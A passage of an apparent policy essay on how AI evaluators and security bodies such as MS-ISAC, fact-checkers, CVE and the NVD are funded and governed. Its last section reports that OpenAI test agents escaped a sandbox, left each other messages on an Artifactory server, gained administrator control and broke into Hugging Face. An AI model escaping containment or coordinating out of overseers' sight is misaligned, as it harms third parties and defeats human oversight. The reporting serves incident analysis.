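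Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison factories. The difference was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty comparison factories account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

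The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly too high. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on filters, even if auditors reported their pollution honestly.

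### Which of the four changes worked?

The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that central payment produces honest reports, though people who want a pooled fund for AI evaluation could cite it as proof. The researchers introduced the first three changes together and had too few factories to test each one separately.

There is some evidence about individual parts of the new system. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing and something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat checks probably mattered too. At the comparison factories, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate, which Duflo and colleagues treat as tentative evidence that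 the auditors had realised their work might be checked.

They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without checks, since an auditor could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. They also expect the changes to work better together. If a central pool pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, auditors will compete to be lenient. If auditors are assigned at random but paid too little, they can't afford to take the measurements. Checks without random assignment are weak because lenient auditors still win repeat business.

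The most reasonable conclusion is that the whole package worked and that a pool alone might not have. Proposals for AI that include the pool but not the repeat checks rely on the part with the least separate evidence.

### What would carry over to AI

The general problem is the same, in that whoever selects and pays the evaluator has an interest in the result, and an evaluator who wants more work knows this. Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has this conflict, but caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

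Repeat checks are harder in AI because there is often no agreed right answer. Two colleges that sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers, whereas honest evaluators looking for deceptive behaviour in the same model may disagree because they ran different tests. Repeat checks in AI would need saved copies of the model and records of the first test, so that a second evaluator could at least repeat that test exactly.

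An alternative would be to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. A fund could ask a developer to prepare a version of a model with a hidden flaw, mix it in with ordinary versions, and pay evaluators partly by how often they found the flaw. This would measure accuracy without anyone needing to know the truth about the real models, but it would reward evaluators for finding the kinds of fault people know how to plant.

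Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a few organisations can assess a frontier AI model in depth, and some of them specialise in a single subject. It would make no sense to assign a biosecurity group at random to inspect a company's monitoring software. Evaluators also need weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such settings, so a central body might rotate a few suitable evaluators every two or three years.

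The Gujarat factories could not lawfully refuse an audit, and the regulator could close a factory that did. AI companies mostly admit evaluators by choice, so a company could turn away an assigned evaluator it disliked. The money in the pool was also raised for the study rather than collected from the factories, so the experiment did not test whether companies would keep paying into a fund that financed unwelcome reports.

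The results on pollution suggest that honest reports change behaviour when somebody acts on them. A truthful finding about an AI company may have little effect if no regulator, customer or insurer responds, however well the payment system works.

### The money in AI evaluation

Money for AI evaluation grew quickly in 2026. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, while its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but even spread over three years, $71 million would be nearly $24 million a year.

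METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for joint work by METR and RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's other donors include foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss-of-control risks.

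METR refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees. It does not charge for its risk assessments, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR has a wide range of donors and does not depend financially on the companies it assesses, but donors may still influence which subjects it studies. People who give to METR probably worry about losing control of AI, so a study of biased hiring software would be harder to justify to them.

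Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote auditing and develop standards for it. AVERI does not plan to become a major auditor itself. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would fund 14 staff for two years. At that rate, the $7.5 million would last about 14 months.

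Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding. AVERI accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, provided they are not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these are people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, and an engineer's personal donation differs from a payment by the company. But an employee may also own shares in the company. Under its stricter rule, METR does not have to judge each donor's motives.

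Two other AVERI donors would benefit if auditing became common. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could apply, and Fathom campaigns for licensed evaluators. AVERI openly advocates auditing, so their money probably doesn't change its main position, but it could influence which design for an auditing system AVERI favors.

Investors are also paying for evaluation. Vals AI, a for-profit company, builds tests of how well models perform tasks in particular industries. According to CNBC, it grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors can supply money faster than most foundations, and a company with paying customers need not apply for grants. But investors expect a return, so Vals AI has to sell something people will buy repeatedly. A bank choosing a model for its legal department will pay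 to know which one reads contracts best. It is less likely to pay for research on whether a model might resist being shut down, since the bank would bear only a tiny part of the harm if one did.

Commercial evaluators are therefore likely to do well in subjects where customers benefit directly, leaving governments and donors to pay for research on rarer and larger dangers.

### Free access as a form of payment

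METR refuses the companies' money, but developers give it access to models and a large number of free tokens, the units in which they bill for the use of a model. A theft revealed the scale of this support. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given it, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. Nobody noticed for weeks. METR disclosed the theft itself and believes the attackers did not reach sensitive information (METR, 2026).

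That sum is more than 4% of METR's contributions in 2024. It is the value of what thieves used, not of what METR normally uses, but few non-profits could lose so much of a supply without noticing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits.

Free credits for public models make METR mildly dependent on the companies that provide them. Anyone can buy access to these models, so if a company withdrew its credits, METR could keep testing by paying the normal price from its donations. It would have to run fewer tests or raise more money.

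Evaluators also depend on companies for access to unreleased models, which money cannot buy. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). By Pfeffer and Salancik's criteria, an evaluator in this position is about as dependent as an organisation can be, because the access is essential to its work, the company alone decides whether to grant it, and nobody else can supply it. A company can also withdraw access much faster than a foundation can cancel a grant, since it only has to close an account.

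Working with four companies gives METR only limited protection. If one withdrew, METR could still report on the other three, but the company that withdrew might have wanted its models left out of the report.

METR has published harsh criticism of Anthropic and kept its access, so dependence doesn't always lead to silence. It could still affect smaller choices, such as which of two awkward questions to ask first. Evaluators could make this easier to judge by publishing the value of the free credits they receive each year and by paying for public models themselves when they can afford it. Neither step would help with internal models, for which the only real remedy is a rule that takes the decision about access away from the company. The European Union's code of practice goes some way towards this. As Kahn notes, it directs developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external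 evaluators free access.

### MS-ISAC after the federal money

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is an older network whose central body lost government funding. It collects information about cyberattacks from American state and local governments, warns its members and helps them respond. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it, and its members include cities, school districts, hospitals and police departments.

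Federal funding, which began in 2005, allowed MS-ISAC to offer free membership. In 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ended a $10 million partnership with the operator, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), and the last federal support stopped on 30 September. According to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*, the federal government said that its cybersecurity priorities had changed and that MS-ISAC duplicated other federal programmes. MS-ISAC began charging fees.

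When its federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Only 21 states and two territories remained. About half of the other remaining members belonged through memberships their states had bought to cover local governments.

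Some members left because they could not pay. Washington State had a budget deficit, and its departure took nearly 500 local organisations out of the network. Many states had already passed their budgets when the fees arrived. Kentucky, by contrast, reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the price. Members who join for free may not value the service much, so the 70% fall probably overstates how much useful activity the network lost.

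Organisations that left no longer receive MS-ISAC's ransomware alerts, technical signs of current attacks or advice on defending against them. They may also pay more for insurance, since insurers consider whether a customer belongs to such a group. Remaining members get a reduced service because the operator cut staff and automated some of the work. New members now take a guided tour of a website instead of being welcomed by an employee.

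The operator, the Center for Internet Security, says in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* that the overall effect on its threat intelligence has been minimal and in some ways positive. It has an obvious reason to reassure paying customers, but the figures give its claim some support. MS-ISAC still collects data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, only slightly fewer than before. The data might still decline later, because the operator had only recently begun removing thousands of local governments that had neither paid nor cancelled.

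Fees also mean that the centre now has to satisfy the states, rather than a federal agency as it did when Washington paid, and it may become more responsive to them. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) describes a new interim board that gives members more say over policies and priorities, which is what resource dependence would lead one to expect. Kizzee, a senior vice president at the operator, presents passing 5,000 members under the new model as steady growth and does not mention the 18,574.

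The poorest members have the least influence under this arrangement. Of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million, 254 get free or discounted membership. A small town that leaves saves some money, but the whole network loses whatever the town's sensors would have detected. This loss matters because attackers often try a method on weak targets first. A fee cannot easily account for it, because the town would be paying partly to protect its neighbours.

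MS-ISAC survived because its operator, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), had other income. CIS spent about $1 million a month of its own money on MS-ISAC in 2025 and has not said how long its smaller current subsidies will last. One sponsor paid for MS-ISAC for two decades, but it now has thousands of customers who can regularly reconsider, and their renewals are uncertain too. Texas bought a statewide membership only up to November 2026, and Connecticut found the money for its fee but could not say whether it would do so again.

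### The fact-checkers after Meta

The fact-checkers had the opposite problem, because the members lost funding while the central body remained. The International Fact-Checking Network certifies organisations that follow its code of principles, which requires them to disclose their methods, corrections and funding. The network belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism non-profit. Meta paid many of the certified organisations to find faults in its own product by checking posts on its platforms.

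In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Nearly 160 projects around the world were taking part at the time, about a third of all active fact-checkers, according to Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). The programme continued in other countries, but organisations there now had to plan for losing it too. Francisco reports in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (2026) that Meta was the main source of revenue for the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center.

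The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed the certified organisations and received replies from 141 of them in 71 countries. Meta's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025. Grants became the largest source at 46.2%, but their share rose by less than one percentage point, so most of their lead over Meta came from the fall in Meta's share. The averages for the different sources add up to more than 100%, probably because each leaves out organisations with no income from that source. They are therefore a better guide to the direction of change than to how the field's total funding is divided.

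The effects on staff are clearer. The share of organisations that had cut full-time staff rose from 14.9% in 2024 to 38.3% in 2025. About three-quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The share covering climate science fell from 75% to 56%, and coverage of every other subject in the survey also fell.

Most of them kept operating, however. PolitiFact (2026) reported 437 active fact-checkers in mid-2026, only 27 fewer than at the 2024 peak. The survey also found that the share working with partners at least monthly rose from 35% to 58%, and that 62% of the organisations gained audience. A count of active organisations misses most of the damage, because a team that has gone from eight people to three still counts as one fact-checker. The survey also cannot include organisations that have closed.

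Just over half of the organisations received support from the network in 2025, such as grants, help with legal costs or travel money. But certification, the network's main function, could not replace Meta's payments, because a certificate shows that an organisation meets a standard and does not oblige anyone to hire it. AI evaluators that adopt a common standard could end up in the same position if AI companies lost interest in hiring them.

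Both networks outlived their main funder. MS-ISAC's members lost a shared service but still had their own budgets, so those that could pay lost fairly little. The fact-checkers lost their wages, though they kept their shared standards. An AI network whose central body pays the evaluators would run both risks, because the evaluators would lose their income as well as their coordination if that body failed.

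### Why several sponsors can still fail together

An evaluator with a single sponsor has a substantial chance of losing it within a decade, even if the sponsor is likely to renew in any given year. Suppose the sponsor renews with 95% probability each year. The chance of ten renewals in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that the sponsor leaves within ten years.

Now suppose the evaluator has three such sponsors, can operate on the money from any one of them, and never replaces a sponsor that leaves. If the sponsors decide independently, the chance that at least one is still paying after ten years is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. But if the evaluator has hired so many people that it needs all three, its chance of keeping them all for ten years is 21%, which is lower than its chance of keeping a single sponsor.

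The figure of 94% also assumes that the sponsors decide independently. Suppose that each year there is a 3% chance of an event that makes all three leave at once, such as a change of government or a stock-market crash. If each sponsor's overall chance of renewing is still 95% a year, the chance that at least one remains after ten years falls to 73%. Adding more sponsors hardly helps, because the chance of avoiding the shared event for ten years is only 74% (0.97¹⁰). Adding evaluators with a common blind spot has limited benefit for the same reason.

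These probabilities are illustrative, but the fact-checkers had a year much like this. While Meta was leaving, TikTok's average share of their revenue fell from 11.9% to 5.1%, and the US government closed its aid agency, USAID, which had supported news media in many countries. An organisation that had divided its income between Meta, TikTok and American aid could have lost part of all three within months. Local governments had a similar problem because the administration that ended MS-ISAC's funding was also shrinking CISA, which could have provided some of the same services.

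AI evaluators have more kinds of donor than most fact-checkers did, though some of their funding probably rises and falls together. Several of METR's and AVERI's donors made their fortunes in technology or finance, and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives to both. A sharp fall in technology shares could make many donors cautious at the same time. It could also reduce what AI companies spend on outside evaluation and what investors put into firms like Vals AI.

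To reduce this risk, an evaluator should look for sponsors that would leave for different reasons, such as a European government, an American foundation and an insurer. It should also keep reserves, because a year's spending in the bank gives it time to find another sponsor. The Center for Internet Security had enough money of its own to fund MS-ISAC during its change to fees. Only 22.6% of the fact-checkers thought that their reserves, variety of income sources or long-term commitments would get them through a disruption.

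## The CVE register of software flaws and its funding crisis of 2025

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a register that gives each publicly known software flaw one identifier, so that a researcher in Tokyo and a bank in Toronto can check that they mean the same flaw. It has run since 1999 and computer security professionals worldwide rely on it, but it has only one sponsor. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that used to fund MS-ISAC, pays for it through a contract with the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit. In April 2025 that contract came within hours of lapsing.

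A related American service, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), has been falling behind since February 2024. These delays have probably caused users more trouble than the CVE funding crisis, because CVE never stopped operating.

### How a flaw gets its number

Suppose a researcher finds that a flaw in a file-sharing program lets strangers read private files, and reports it to the program's maker. If the maker is a CVE numbering authority, an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers, it assigns one to the flaw. If not, the researcher can go to another authority that covers the product, or to an authority of last resort, which handles flaws that no other authority covers. The identifier consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2017-0144, which identifies the Windows flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited.

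The authority usually keeps the details private while programmers write a fix. It then publishes a record describing the flaw and the affected product. The NVD, which NIST runs, automatically copies new records within about an hour, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

NVD analysts then "enrich" the record. They can add a severity score, the type of programming mistake, useful links, and a machine-readable list of affected versions. A hospital's security software can use that list to work out which computers need an update. Without the list, somebody has to read the description and check by hand, or the hospital has to buy the information from a company.

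### Who runs the register

Several hundred organisations, most of them software companies, act as numbering authorities. Organisations called Roots recruit and supervise groups of these authorities, and Top-Level Roots supervise the Roots. MITRE runs the shared systems and serves as the programme's secretariat.

The CVE Board sets the rules. Its members in September 2026 included people from Microsoft, GitHub, Panasonic, CISA and NIST, according to that month's minutes (CVE Board, 2026). At the meeting they discussed authorities that group several separate flaws under one number. They agreed to prepare a vote on changing "should" to "must" in the rule that each flaw gets its own number, and to draft penalties that start with a notice and can end in removal from the programme. The International Network of AI institutes has nothing comparable.

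However, the board has no authority over the funding. According to the CVE Board (2026) minutes for 21 January, a member repeated a request to see MITRE's contract with CISA, and the secretariat again could not provide it. The board therefore writes the rules for the whole network without knowing the terms on which its centre operates.

### Two days in April 2025

On 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, told the board that the contract would expire the next day. He warned that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security products, incident response and critical infrastructure, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

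The letter leaked almost immediately. Beardsley (2025), a board member, writes in *CVE Marches On* that he heard about it in about a dozen group chats before he found it in his own email.

MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the CVE website would stay up but add no new entries after 16 April. Old records would have remained readable, and numbering authorities that had already reserved numbers could have kept labelling flaws for a while. But those authorities publish through the central systems, so users would have lost the one place to look up new flaws.

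That night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, and announced the extension on Wednesday morning (Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025)). The contract was worth $57.8 million and the option ran to 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. At a board meeting the same day, people from CISA and MITRE assured members several times that the programme would continue.

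By Wednesday, a group of board members had also announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to keep the programme stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025).

CISA and MITRE gave different explanations. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said there had been "no funding issue" but a contract administration issue, which the agency resolved before the contract lapsed. MITRE said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the programme going, according to IT Brew's *CISA finds funding for Mitre’s CVE program* (2025). The contract had an unused option, which supports Hartman's account because CISA did not have to negotiate a new contract overnight. But MITRE's wording suggests that CISA had to find money, which is odd if funding was never the problem. On either account, a delay inside one agency threatened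 a register used worldwide, and the board had one day's notice.

### Who runs and pays for CVE now

The extension ended in March 2026 without an interruption. In January the board had heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond it. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) then reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date. Brumfield's sources believed that CVE had moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told the trade publication CSO that the programme was "fully funded" (longform.social, 2026).

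So MITRE still runs the register and CISA still pays for it. The inspector general described the same arrangement in May 2026.

This is an improvement on an 11-month extension, but it is hard to say how large. The claim about a protected budget line comes from unnamed sources, and ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the board could not see what was in the new contract. Katie Noble, a board member who works at Intel, still called funding a large issue in the spring and worried about the "human glue" holding the programme together, according to IT Brew's *The industry’s beloved CVE program is due for a change* (2026). In October, Lindsey Cerkovnik, whom Noble may have had in mind, was preparing to leave CISA after nearly six years, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*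 (2026). Cerkovnik helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws and sat on the CVE board.

Congress could make the arrangement more secure by writing CISA's role into law. In June 2026 lawmakers were planning to do this through an amendment to the 2027 defence bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. A law would make it harder for an official to let the programme lapse through inattention, but it would also make American control more permanent, which some foreign users dislike. Board members had discussed earlier draft language in January. As far as they knew, nobody had consulted the programme about it, and several were uneasy about detailed legislation because flexibility had served CVE well.

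### The Foundation, the European database and GCVE

Rival organisations were forming to replace the register when CISA extended the contract (CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*). The three best-known alternatives would each change something different.

| | CVE Foundation | European Vulnerability Database | GCVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Members of the CVE board | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | CIRCL, an incident response centre in Luxembourg |
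| What it would change | Who owns and funds the existing register | Where Europeans look up flaws | Who may issue numbers |
| Identifiers | CVE numbers | Its own numbers, shown beside CVE numbers | Its own numbers, with a code for existing CVE entries |
| If CVE stopped | It could offer to take over | It would lose a main source of new entries | Its members could keep issuing numbers |

The Foundation's plan would disturb users least, because everyone would keep the same CVE numbers. A commentator in Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* claims that the Foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over the contract. That claim is untested, because CISA kept the programme. Even with five funders, the register would still have one centre, which could fail for reasons other than money.

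An EU law of 2022 had already required ENISA to build the database it opened in May 2025, although daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* lists it among the effects of CVE's near-collapse. The database gives Europe a public service under its own control, but it is a weaker safeguard than it appears because much of its content comes from CVE. ENISA also took on a larger role in the CVE programme when it became a Root in November 2025, which suggests that it sees the database as an addition to CVE rather than a replacement.

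GCVE goes furthest towards decentralisation. Each participating organisation receives a code and can then issue numbers without asking a central body for them. The code forms part of the identifier, so two organisations cannot issue the same one by accident. Code 0 stands for the existing register, so CVE-2017-0144 becomes GCVE-0-2017-0144. Somebody still has to keep the list of codes, but that is a much smaller job than MITRE's, and members could carry on for some time if nobody did it. However, two organisations can easily give the same flaw different numbers.

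### One flaw with two numbers

Even within CVE, the same flaw has received two identifiers. In September 2023 Google published CVE-2023-4863 for a flaw in how its Chrome browser handled WebP images. The faulty code was in a free library that many other programs also used. About two weeks later Google published a second identifier, CVE-2023-5129, for the flaw in the library.

A company that looked up only the first number could have updated Chrome and left the same flaw in its other software. Looking up both could have led it to treat the flaw as two problems and spend time on each. Google soon withdrew the second number as a duplicate, and the first record now lists the library as well as the browser.

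Google could fix the confusion within days because the same authority had issued both numbers in the same register. If an American and a European register had each issued a number, neither could have cancelled the other's. Somebody would have had to notice that the descriptions matched and publish the connection.

Matching the entries in two registers would take a lot of work at the present volume. If each register received 60,000 flaws a year and an analyst needed five minutes to match each one, the matching would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three people working full time. It would be wasteful for every large company to employ three people to do this. One organisation could do the matching for everybody, but it would then be a new central body, and users would depend on it much as they depend on MITRE.

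There is still a good case for having several registers. Many experts criticised CVE as a single point of failure, according to IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), and the funding crisis of April 2025 showed they were right. Several registers could also make numbering faster. Eylam Milner, whose company Echo is a numbering authority, told IT Pro that some flaws get a number almost immediately while others wait weeks or months, depending on who is responsible. A researcher facing a long wait could go to another register instead.

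A second opinion is useful on severity too. The inspector general had two specialists independently score each of 69 flaws by the industry's standard method, and their assessments were identical for only 8. Scoring evidently involves a good deal of judgement, and a user may learn something from seeing two scores that differ.

But people can use the same name for a flaw and still disagree about how serious it is. The strongest arrangement would probably be one set of identifiers, with several organisations able to issue and publish them and keep full copies of the records. GCVE's treatment of old CVE numbers is a step in that direction. After the crisis, some private firms reserved blocks of CVE numbers, which would have let them keep naming flaws for a while but would not have replaced the shared list.

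### The slow decline of the National Vulnerability Database

The NVD's troubles also began with a contract. Its analysts work for a contractor, and in January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor NIST was using. The contract was open only to small businesses, so NIST knew by July 2022 that it would need a new supplier before February 2024. It did not have one until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November.

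CISA had also been paying for part of the NVD. It contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 financial year, about half of the total, and nothing the year after. The NIST manager in charge did not want to ask for more money because his laboratory had other priorities. NIST's leadership moved funds to the database only after enrichment had been at a near standstill for more than a month.

NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspector general calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. Even with every analyst trained and working only on enrichment, NIST could have processed about 5,300 a month, and it never exceeded 5,000 in any month through the end of 2025. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

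Delays also affected some of the most urgent flaws, those that attackers are already using, which CISA lists in a catalogue. The inspector general examined 226 additions to this catalogue from February 2024 onwards and found that NIST had taken more than one working day to enrich 34% of them. The one-day standard is the inspector general's own and is demanding, but federal agencies had only two weeks to fix these flaws.

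The obvious substitute was CISA's own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, which began in May 2024. CISA invited NIST to collaborate on it and offered a joint announcement, but NIST did not take up the offer of an announcement. NIST could not use the results at first because its system had no way to show that an entry came from another source, and it did not finish fixing this until March 2025. Meanwhile, both agencies hired the same contractor and duplicated each other's work on flaws at least 21,000 times. The inspector general put the waste at only about $200,000, but the duplication also took up analysts' time, which was scarcer than money.

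CISA's programme did not fully replace the NVD either. In December 2024, CISA stopped listing affected versions in machine-readable form, partly because the work took so long. This left NIST as the only government source of the information that automated security tools need most.

Users had trouble finding out how serious the problems were. NIST's public dashboard gave wrong figures for at least four months of 2025, and at the end of that year its last update on the backlog was more than nine months old. In April 2024, more than 50 security professionals had written to Congress and the Commerce Secretary about the lack of information, and the organiser said neither NIST nor the department replied. When the inspector general later surveyed the signatories, 75% of those who answered relied less on the NVD than before, although 80% still thought it offered something unique. The 75% figure is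 probably too high for users as a whole, because people who sign a letter of complaint are not typical users. The database still had about 300,000 users in the 30 days before 7 April 2026.

MITRE's letter gave a date on which new CVE entries would stop, and the contract was extended by the next morning. The NVD had no such deadline, and its backlog kept growing for almost two years after the letter to Congress.

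NIST (2026) says that from 15 April 2026 it will still list every flaw but will add details only to those that meet its priority criteria, and that it will no longer routinely score a flaw that already has a score. Users can request details on other flaws by email. NIST also moved the older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled", which shortened the queue but left the records incomplete.

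This was a reasonable decision. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. But users of unusual software, such as a small hospital with an old scanner, may now get less help. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

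### Flaws found by AI

AI is making the problem worse for both services. In May 2026 the inspector general projected more than 60,000 new flaws for the year. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that the register already had more than 67,000 by 18 September, and that a forecasting site expected about 96,000 by December. That would average about 8,000 a month, while the NVD had never processed more than 5,000 in a month.

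Advanced models such as Claude Mythos can search code for flaws much faster than people, and they account for part of this growth. Madison Ficorilli, a CVE board member who works at GitHub, said in the spring that vulnerability reports there had more than tripled from one three-month period to the next, and that the quality of CVE entries had fallen. Some AI-written reports look convincing but describe flaws that do not exist, and a person may need an hour to find that out.

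More reports should be good for security in the long run, since attackers have similar tools and will find many of the same flaws. But they help only if somebody can check them and fix the flaws. In *VDB Woes*, Jericho (2026) writes that the two biggest difficulties in running a vulnerability database are the time that analysis takes and the fact that the work never ends.

CISA responded in September with a paper on moving the CVE programme from growth to quality, with measures for governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical because CISA had not released the figures it would measure progress against and had not addressed the problem of identifying software. CISA's paper also sets no deadlines.

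### Gold Eagle

Meanwhile, on 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon work with companies to find, check and fix software flaws with the help of AI. An executive order of 2 June had called for it, and participation is voluntary (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The White House (2026) promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before".

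The working version of Gold Eagle is more modest. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), it takes in reports, checks whether they are valid and removes duplicates. Reports that pass go to VINCE, the platform where CISA already coordinates private disclosure between researchers and software makers. Gold Eagle therefore deals mostly with flaws before they become public, while CVE gives them identifiers when they are made public. If 30 people using the same AI model report the same flaw, merging the reports early would save the software maker from reading all 30.

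When Gold Eagle launched, the government had not named an agency to run it day to day, or explained how it would protect sensitive reports or fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, called it "a coordination process wearing a technical system's clothes" in Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026). The same article criticises Gold Eagle for duplicating CVE, the NVD and other systems. This seems overstated for CVE, since Gold Eagle does not issue public identifiers. The overlap is more worrying where Gold Eagle ranks flaws by urgency, because NIST and CISA had recently spent two years doing each other's work.

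The other common objection is that fixing flaws is harder than finding them. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that CISA's catalogue of flaws already under attack has more than 1,600 entries, and that federal agencies are missing the deadlines for fixing them. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to write a fix or install one. Experts interviewed in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. That would help a hospital with two security staff and 500 overdue updates, although the hospital would still need someone to install them.

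## How the AI incidents of 2026 were investigated

There is a customary way to report a software flaw to the company that has to fix it, but in the summer of 2026 there was none for reporting that an AI agent had escaped from a test and broken into someone else's computers. The companies and governments involved decided whom to tell as they went along.

The main case began at OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests in a closed environment with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

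### The warnings inside OpenAI

Since May, agents had been leaving messages for one another on Artifactory, a server they could install software from. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team noticed some of this activity around 26 May, along with agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

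A week later the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of the server, so they took it offline and closed the routes the agents had used. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the messages or understand their importance. Responders let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents found another way out the next day.

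Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That description is fair, but part of the trouble was that different people saw different parts of the problem. A security engineer could treat a compromised server as a repair job, and a researcher could treat the messages as odd model behaviour. OpenAI now says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. These people all worked for one company, whose managers could have ordered them to share what they had seen, which would be harder to arrange across separate organisations.

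OpenAI handled the software flaw itself much better. On 6 July, the day after finding the compromise, it reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. More reports followed, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog's release notes credited OpenAI with eight CVE entries. OpenAI's staff knew what to do because reporting a flaw to its maker is routine in software, but the company set out to write a protocol for escalating misaligned behaviour only after the incident.

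### How two companies found they had the same case

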